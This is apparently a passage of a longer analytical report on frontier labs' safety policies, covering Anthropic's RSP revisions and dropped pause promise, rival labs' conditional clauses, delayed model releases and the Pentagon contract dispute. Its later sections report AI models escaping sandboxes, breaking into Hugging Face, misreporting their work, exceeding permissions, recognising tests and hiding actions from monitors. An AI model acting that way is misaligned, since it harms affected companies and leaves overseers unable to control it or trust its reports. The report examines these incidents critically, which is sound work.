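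A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to act. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, this exception covered only an "extreme emergency" in 2023, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic broadened it in version 2.

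| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | More flexible tests, and full testing every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New thresholds; no more promise to define each level's tests one level ahead |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No more promise to pause alone; new public risk reports and safety goals |
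| 3.1 | April 2026 | A statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Anthropic's trust may request outside review of risk reports |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | A new definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | A new definition of the threshold for automated AI research |

Two of these changes came just as the old rules were about to matter. Anthropic relaxed the rule on insiders in the month it first used Level 3 safeguards. On 10 February 2026, it wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but this was becoming harder to rule out. Full automation was a threshold that, once crossed, would have required the company to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed both the threshold and the requirement.

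Anthropic had been considering the change long before making it, although the timing looks bad. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, as saying that staff could follow early discussion of something like version 3 in January 2025.

### Plans for the company and recommendations for the industry

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes a table that lists what the company plans to do regardless of what others do alongside what it thinks the entire industry should do. For models that could help novices make known weapons, these plans and recommendations are similar, and Anthropic promises to keep at least its existing safeguards.

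Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its own plans differ much more for models that could automate AI research. The policy still includes an absolute standard, but only as a recommendation that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including a leading state, could cause a catastrophe much more easily by using or stealing it. That would probably require security good enough to resist most state-backed thieves. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep central records of its AI development, test its models' behaviour and publish the results. It expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but says it cannot guarantee the safety of such advanced AI alone.

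Anthropic added two kinds of public document in return. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists non-binding goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months assesses the danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing the risk from other developers, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and report what it did to warn the public and seek regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the company's trust must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it.

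### The three commitments in Appendix A

Two commitments are all that remains of Anthropic's promise to delay. They are in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, and apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if its arrival coincides with a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. Anthropic specified in July that the second test is not met if AI tools keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. A model could therefore do a great deal of AI research without triggering either commitment.

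If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The top labs are typically weeks apart and do not reveal everything their unreleased models can do, so Anthropic may never have the clear evidence that the commitment requires.

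The next commitment applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay its own models until it does. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from this duty. If five competitors each had an independent 80% chance of providing the evidence, the chance that all five would is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

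The third commitment applies when a single competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to match it but need not delay anything. This commitment is not limited to highly capable models, so it is the most likely of the three to affect what the company does soon. Williams and Freund welcomed it as support for a race to the top and hoped other companies would copy it.

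None of these commitments requires a delay in what may be the most likely situation, where several labs are close together and only some are careful. In April, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, and in the current text it says it would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic says it already had this freedom under version 3.0 and that the addition did not significantly change the policy. The clarification is useful because a reader might have taken the list of commitments as exhaustive. But any company is free to pause its own work, so the clause by itself does not distinguish Anthropic from an ordinary firm.

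### Whether a lone pause would make the world less safe

Anthropic bases the change on a collective action problem, one that developers could solve together but not alone. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. In February it wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for, and the July version repeats those words.

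The argument depends first on what the other developers would do. Anthropic is probably right that most would continue, and in the earlier toy model of six equal labs, one lab stopping for good caused a delay of only about five months. But the fastest developers would set the pace, and they are not necessarily the least careful. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind took the lead with safeguards close to Anthropic's, a pause would do much less harm than if a lab with hardly any safeguards took it.

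The length of the pause matters too. A lab that stopped for several years would probably lose its best researchers, its customers and its access to the most capable models, but one that stopped for a month would lose little of this and could put more staff on safety in the meantime. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in 2026 and stayed at the frontier. Anthropic's argument is strong against a promise that could force it to stop for years, but it does not justify dropping a promise to pause for shorter periods.

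Anthropic also has to show that its own model adds little risk. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to stop if others were going ahead and Anthropic was "not actually contributing any additional risk". That can be true of misuse if, for example, a terrorist can already get the same help from another company's unprotected model.

The argument that pausing alone barely reduces risk is much less plausible for accidents inside a lab. Suppose four labs each have an independent 2% chance per year of losing control of a dangerous system. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. If one lab pauses, it falls to 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. The pause removes nearly all of that lab's 2 points, even though the other three continue. A lab could still argue that its safety research reduces the others' risk by more than 2 points, but that claim needs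 its own evidence.

Finally, a pause might change what others do. Williams and Freund thought it would be a credible signal of danger and could prompt others to address the collective action problem. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, expects the opposite in today's politics. He thinks a lone pause would make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He also thinks the leader of a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. Nobody has tested either prediction with a long and costly pause. OpenAI later promised to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic had, which shows that rivals sometimes copy a step that demands fairly little of them. This is weak evidence that they would copy one that demands much more.

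### The case for the new rule

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky defended the change as his own view of how to fix a flawed design, and competition was not his main argument. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted to make companies work harder on safeguards, to try out practices that could later become law, and to build agreement about the risks.

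Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked well when it set a target that was difficult but achievable. Making models hard to trick into helping with biological weapons required many teams to cooperate, and he believes Anthropic would not have managed it without something like the policy. But Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the thresholds for the higher levels within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to protect the models against states by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) cited the RAND Corporation's finding that the highest level of security is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

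An unachievable target also gave the company a reason to misjudge its models. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would force a ruinous pause, staff would be under pressure to conclude that it had not. Karnofsky thinks staff can be more honest in a Risk Report, because a bad result carries no automatic penalty.

Such pressure could affect the decision because the evidence about risk was uncertain. Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But neither those tests nor a long laboratory trial showed that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but an ambiguous result could not persuade them.

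Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They compared three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but by its own reasoning it would then have lost its influence. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to claim that its contribution to the danger was small. Or it could openly drop the promise and add other measures. They preferred the third option, and noted that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place.

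Their objection to the exception also applies to version 3, because Anthropic can still justify a risky model by arguing that it adds little to the danger others create. Publication and board approval make this argument harder to abuse but do not remove the temptation. Williams and Freund also observed that Anthropic had reversed the default. It used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals did not have similar ones, and now it starts from weaker safeguards, which it strengthens if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

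That reversal goes further than the argument about competition justifies. The argument supports going ahead when a rival has already created the danger, and the old footnote covered that case. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic is now willing to cross a dangerous threshold first. If it did, its model would create the new risk rather than add slightly to an existing one. One forum writer similarly argued that "careful" and "careless" describe how a developer behaves rather than a fixed trait. A lab that drops its precautions to keep up with a careless rival is no longer the careful lab whose influence the argument was meant to preserve.

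Anthropic was probably right to abandon a rule that might have required it to pause alone for years over security it could not achieve. It could have replaced that rule with a promise of shorter pauses, or kept the old default and stated the exception prominently. Williams and Freund suggested other promises that would have been only a small burden, such as minimum staffing for the goals in the Roadmap. They also thought that, if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic's own reasoning implies that it should push harder for regulation.

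### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Mowshowitz separated the merits of the new rule from what Anthropic owes for breaking the old one. He thought announcing the change early was better than quietly breaking the rule later, and he knew of hardly anyone who wanted Anthropic to pause purely because it had said it would. But people had relied on the promise, and he thought breaking it would make later agreements harder, both with Anthropic and among labs and governments.

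The main evidence for this view comes from Oliver Habryka, a long-standing critic of the company. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them, as Odysseus had himself bound to the mast. He had been questioning them about Anthropic's apparent retreat from an earlier understanding that it would not push AI capabilities forward, and they offered the policy as the firmer commitment. Habryka agreed that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he thought the company should never have published it and should be held accountable.

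He also cited an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. Thomas agreed that this quotation was a bad example. But he conceded that the first version and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the promises sound much firmer than they were, and that this showed poor judgement, including his own.

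Karnofsky answered that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He acknowledged that readers could easily get the impression of a binding promise, and wished the original policy had not given that impression so strongly. But he was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen of who had promised what and who had made important plans because of it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, thought it was clear that Anthropic and its staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas accepted that the promise had played some part in recruiting, but said the purpose of the voluntary commitments had been to make regulation more likely.

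Anthropic can defend the withdrawal on the policy's wording alone. It followed its own procedure for changing the policy, and no one has shown that it trained or released a model in breach of the pause rule while that rule was in force. But it removed the rule rather than use the exception it had written for competition, and by its own account the situation the new rule guards against had not arisen. In May 2025, months after staff had begun discussing a replacement, it published version 2.2 and still called the policy a public commitment. People who believed that had good reason to feel misled.

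Breaking the promise counts against Anthropic under the self-set standard, even if the new rule is better. Anthropic is judged less harshly under the replacement baseline, because an ordinary firm would probably have made no such promise and would not now publish comparable risk reports. But Anthropic still has obligations to people who took jobs there, or supported it, because of the promise. It also has to persuade them that its new commitments will last longer, which is harder now that it has broken this one.

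### How such clauses can loosen one another

OpenAI's safeguards also depend on what its rivals do. Its April 2025 framework has a clause similar to Anthropic's that lets it change its own requirements. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that a rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, announce the change, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

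In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards to the whole industry because they do much less good if only some labs adopt them. It wrote that it might not adopt them itself unless others did. Anthropic made much the same distinction a year later. Meta's framework, also from February 2025, depends on rivals less directly. Meta asks whether its model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a rival's release of an equally dangerous model could make Meta's own seem acceptable.

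| Framework | What triggers the clause | What the company may do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A rival at or near a threshold lacks equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the danger and lobby the US government |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Rivals are close and not all have strong safeguards | Go ahead without meeting its industry-wide recommendations | Approval by the board and trust if rivals' risk is a major reason |
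| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements | Stay more protective than that rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar safeguards | Not adopt some safeguards itself | No detailed condition |

Each clause may be reasonable by itself, but together they can have a larger effect than any company intended. Suppose the world's total risk from AI is 100 on an invented scale, and a careless developer raises it to 120. Three other labs then loosen their safeguards in turn, each raising the total by 5% and considering that too small to matter. The total goes to 126, then 132.3, then about 138.9. Together, the three careful labs have added almost as much risk as the careless one, although each truthfully described its own step as small. If each of the three then loosens again by the same amount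 in response to the others' changes, the total reaches about 161.

OpenAI's condition limits this by requiring a lab to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to, so a lab that follows it cannot become less careful than the least careful developer. That developer's protections may be very weak, however, and the condition does not prevent a chain in which one lab drops to just above the careless developer and the next drops to just above that lab. A stronger condition would measure every increase in risk from a fixed starting date, so that later labs could not treat earlier loosening as normal.

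Clauses of this kind can also raise standards. If every lab promised to match strong safeguards once all the others had them, and every lab already had them, none would have a reason to weaken its own. But the labs could also all keep that promise without any of them having strong safeguards, since each would be waiting for the rest. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding the new reports that came with it. If those companies copied only Appendix A, every lab that lacked a clear lead could wait for evidence about its rivals before doing more.

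Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell which commitment applies. A lab that wrongly believes a rival has weak safeguards can loosen its own, and the rival can then cite that real change as a reason to weaken its safeguards too.

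## Models held back or delayed

Decisions to hold back models that labs have already built show what the labs will give up in practice, while safety policies describe what they would do with a future model. Anthropic kept its first Claude model private in 2022, and in April 2026 it gave only selected organisations access to its far stronger Mythos Preview. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 after its agents got past their controls, and that September it shelved a nearly finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

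Ordinary firms delay products too, because they fear lawsuits, regulators and angry customers. Under the replacement baseline, a lab therefore earns credit only for the part of a delay that these fears would not have produced:

extra restraint = actual delay − delay an ordinary firm would have chosen

The ordinary firm's delays in this table are rough guesses.

| Decision | Actual delay | Ordinary firm's likely delay | Since then |
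|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022 | About ten months | Two to four months | On sale from March 2023 |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About two months before general access | Several weeks | Fable 5, of the same class, on sale from June 2026 |
| OpenAI's first pause, summer 2026 | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | At least two weeks | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | 11 days | About the same | Training resumed on 1 October |
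| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Two and a half to seven weeks | A few weeks | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it on 17 November |

### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up AI development by showing what such a model could do. The company began selling Claude in March 2023, when the best public models had nearly caught up.

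An ordinary start-up would probably have released the model after a few months of testing, so most of Anthropic's delay was extra restraint. Chatbot companies faced little legal risk in 2022. Meta put an experimental chatbot online that August, and the start-up Character.AI opened its own to the public in September. Google kept LaMDA private, but it had a search business to protect, while Anthropic had almost no customers to lose.

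It was probably also the most expensive of these decisions. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, by one widely repeated estimate, and OpenAI led the consumer market for years afterwards. Anthropic might not have done as well, since it had less computing power to serve a sudden surge of users.

The effect of Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude depended on when OpenAI released a chatbot. If Anthropic could have released Claude at the start of August 2022, holding it back delayed the public race by four months, until OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. If OpenAI had waited until it released GPT-4 the following March, the same decision would have delayed the race by more than seven months. Anthropic's decision would have looked valuable in October 2022 but could have looked futile by January 2023, because OpenAI had since released ChatGPT.

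It is fairer to judge the decision by what Anthropic could have expected in August. If a rival was equally likely to release a chatbot after four months or after sixteen, the expected gain was 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 10 months. Those odds are invented, but a decision with an expected gain of ten months is still a good one if it gains only four.

If OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out partly because of rumours that Anthropic was preparing a chatbot, Anthropic helped start the race even though it had not released Claude to the public. By the logic of Amodei's "race to the top", holding Claude back also had a drawback, because the first company to release a popular chatbot had the best chance to set standards for the rest.

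### Claude 3 and the charge of pushing the frontier

In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version, Opus, beat GPT-4 on most common tests, though it conceded in a footnote that a newer GPT-4 had higher reported scores on some of them. Opus still ended GPT-4's long lead on Epoch AI's index, and critics said Anthropic was now intensifying the race it had tried not to start.

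One forum writer defended the release by asking how it could make OpenAI more careless. If OpenAI brought its next model forward by three months, it would probably cut safety tests or product tests, because it could hardly shorten training when the new model had to beat Claude 3. The writer did not expect GPT-5 to be dangerous enough for this to matter much, but worried that OpenAI would get used to testing less and later miss a real danger. But if a botched release caused public anger, OpenAI might test the next model more thoroughly.

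The writer doubted that OpenAI would move safety researchers to other work, since their skills differ, and thought outsiders would have heard if the company had taken back the computing power it promised its superalignment team. The team was reportedly short of computing power from the start, so Claude 3 did not cause the shortage. But the defence wrongly assumed that outsiders could see how OpenAI treated its safety staff.

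Another worry was that rivals would learn from Claude 3, since researchers can sometimes guess a training method from a new ability in a competitor's product. The writer thought this might speed up AI progress by three months at worst, and probably by much less, because Google had already published strong results for its Gemini Ultra model and OpenAI probably already knew the methods.

Later events fit the worry that Claude 3 would lead rivals to cut safety testing better than the worry that it would speed up their progress. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. It released GPT-4o ten weeks after Claude 3, and some OpenAI employees told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed the safety tests into a single week to meet the launch date. Google was holding its own product event the day after the launch, so Claude 3 was at most one source of the pressure.

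Supporters also said that a strong product would bring Anthropic money and influence it could use for safety. That helps only if its safety work is good. If the work is inadequate, other labs may copy it and wrongly conclude that they are safe.

Early investors and Anthropic employees disagree about whether the company had said it would not be the first to release more capable models. Moskovitz believed it had, and so did another person, who discussed the subject with Amodei in October 2022 and remembered a plan to train frontier models for safety research but sell only the second-best until somebody else raised the public standard. The employees who denied that there was ever a commitment may also be right, because a listener can mistake a founder's sincere description of a plan for a promise. No written promise has become public. Investors who saw the 2023 pitch, which included plans for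 a much larger model, had little reason to expect such restraint, but those who invested in 2021 may have had some.

An ordinary firm would have released Claude 3 at least as early, so the release does not count against Anthropic under the replacement baseline. It counts as a small acceleration under the absence baseline. The most serious complaint is that the company let supporters rely on a plan and did not clearly tell them when the plan changed.

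### The staged release of Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access mainly to organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic considered the model too good at exploiting such flaws for general release. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to ordinary customers.

Anthropic probably lost a public lead by waiting to release Mythos Preview openly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Epoch AI's index until Anthropic matched it in June, and an open release in April might have kept OpenAI out of first place. But the loss was smaller than it looks, because the selected organisations were valuable customers, the announcement brought publicity, and Anthropic might not have had enough chips to serve everyone in April.

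An ordinary firm would also have had good reasons to wait. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and profit-driven companies follow this custom. A firm that released Mythos to everyone at once would have endangered banks and software companies among its own customers, and it could have expected lawsuits from anyone whose systems its users broke into. It would also have risked government intervention, as the suspension of Anthropic's models showed.

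OpenAI later released the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model in stages. This is weak evidence of what an ordinary firm would do, because OpenAI also began with safety aims and had Anthropic's example to follow. Anthropic deserves credit for perhaps a few weeks of the delay, and for giving defenders a head start instead of selling early access to the highest bidder.

### OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face break-in

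In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, with some safeguards reduced, could attack computer systems. The models found flaws in shared software, reached the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause was a research model that OpenAI had built only for internal use.

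OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It used the time to isolate its research systems better and monitor more of them. It held back its largest planned run for longer, to gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended, and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

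On 7 August OpenAI also said it could not rule out that Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, had critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety framework then required it to slow Astra's development until safeguards were ready. OpenAI began releasing the model less than four weeks later, on 3 September, and its *GPT-6 Astra* called it the company's most aligned model.

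OpenAI said the new security rules had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The costs that outsiders can estimate are small for a company of its size. Work on customers' products continued, and experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for investigating the break-in had probably cost $4–15 million. A two-week delay matters when leads are so short, but because the pause was only partial, it may delay the next release by less than two weeks.

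Almost any firm would have stopped for a while after its software broke into another company. Uber, an ordinary profit-driven firm, took its self-driving cars off public roads for about nine months in 2018 after one of them killed a pedestrian. That harm was much worse, and Arizona had suspended Uber's permission to test there. But OpenAI also risked lawsuits and criminal investigations, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI therefore deserves little credit for the two-week pause, though it may deserve some for the longer hold on the largest run.

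OpenAI also faced a less ordinary pressure, the risk of losing researchers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, said in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more of them would have left if the company had not paused. Several senior safety staff had already left. A firm that had never recruited people worried about AI would have faced less of this pressure, so any extra delay this pressure caused counts in the lab's favour, even if its managers gave way reluctantly.

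Anthropic's conduct that summer is a poor baseline. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own, according to Fortune (2026). Each company's announcement pressured the other to show that it was also careful.

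The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. A research model in training, which was supposed to work offline, found a gap in the network controls and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the run. Under rules OpenAI announced in August, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert had top priority, the monitoring worked but OpenAI responded too slowly.

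OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) noted that lawmakers were already pressing the labs to slow down. During the pause, OpenAI had other agents attack its own defences. These agents escaped their test environments and reached the live internet, which led OpenAI to repair several flaws. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that training resumed on 1 October. An ordinary firm would probably have stopped for about as long, since a second escape in three months would have alarmed its lawyers and customers even more than the first.

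### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do without asking. Astra was not the model in the September escape. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that OpenAI had made Astra less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make a model persistent while keeping it within its limits.

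Scrapping the earlier release probably had a modest commercial cost, because GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for less than a month. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI was by then raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so the decision had not driven investors away.

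An agent that exceeds its instructions and misdescribes its work is also a bad product. Businesses connect agents to their files and accounts, and they would want compensation if one deleted records without permission. But software companies often ship products with known faults and fix them later, so shelving the release may have been slightly stricter than normal practice.

The release of GPT-6.2 makes even that credit uncertain. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1, but OpenAI's comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show whether it is. If the fault is nearly as bad as before, OpenAI only delayed releasing a model with it by a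 few weeks.

OpenAI's tests may also make its models look safer than they are. In one test, designed after the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards pursued forbidden targets in 56% of trials, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mowshowitz noted that Astra often recognises when someone is testing it. Mint reported that Britain's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation.

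### Whether to train the model at all

Holding back a release protects the public from people who would misuse the model. It does much less to limit what the model may do inside the lab. The Hugging Face break-in came mainly from a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so no release policy could have prevented it. Someone can also steal an unreleased model, and the lab can use it to help build the next one. OpenAI said it would keep refining the model behind GPT-6.1.

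Under the ideal baseline, the first question is whether the lab should have trained the model at all. Even if the ideal actor had to stay at the frontier, it would have secured its test environments before July. OpenAI believes the safeguards already in its products would have stopped the break-in. Before July, it did not monitor all the research runs in which models used tools. Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If those models took up a quarter of a lab's computing power, monitoring them would use another 5% of the total. OpenAI put much of this in place within weeks, so it could have done so earlier and stayed competitive.

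The timing of a delay matters as well as its length. If a lab waits six weeks after training, the dangerous model exists throughout the wait. Six weeks of preparation before training would delay the product about as much and would also protect against accidents inside the lab. Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists, but smaller models give some warning, and a lab could prepare for the strongest abilities it thinks plausible.

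A stricter ideal would rule out training any model that the lab cannot yet contain. But Anthropic's founders argued that some dangers appear only in very capable systems, and Mythos helped defenders find flaws that others might have exploited. These benefits depend on controlling the model, and the evidence on that is poor. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

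## The Pentagon contract and the rival that took it

The replacement in a comparison like this is usually hypothetical, but early 2026 offered something close to a real example. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February the government cut Anthropic off, and OpenAI reached an agreement with the department the same day.

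### From a contract to a ban

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While these limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

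In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of government work, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

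Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that today's AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He also objected to some surveillance practices that are already legal. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

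About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the department six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. His negotiator, Emil Michael, had just called Anthropic hostile in a memo, but on the morning of 4 March he wrote to Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here". They did not reach a deal.

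### Two laws and two rulings

The government had based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the use of each in a separate court. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law before her, which concerns sabotage by an adversary.

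The other law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under that law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) noted that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivery. The majority found it sufficient that the company's training could constrain military operations. It also concluded that Anthropic was designated because it refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

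The two courts read similar evidence differently. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's claim that a potential operation would break its terms. Lin had found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic fixed the problem. She also found that, before the ban, Amodei had told the department he did not object to the one operation an Anthropic executive had questioned.

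For now, Lin's injunction blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated business, but the department may exclude Anthropic from its own contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse expected it to grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

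The department had a reasonable concern, whether or not the penalties were justified. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception. Commanders would find it very hard to plan around that requirement. But the department could address this concern by choosing another supplier. Lin said it was free to do so, and Amodei had offered to make the switch easy.

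### The terms compared

OpenAI quoted the contract's main clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and claimed that it had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's. OpenAI named the same two red lines as Anthropic and added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. Neither company's full contract is public.

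| Subject | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
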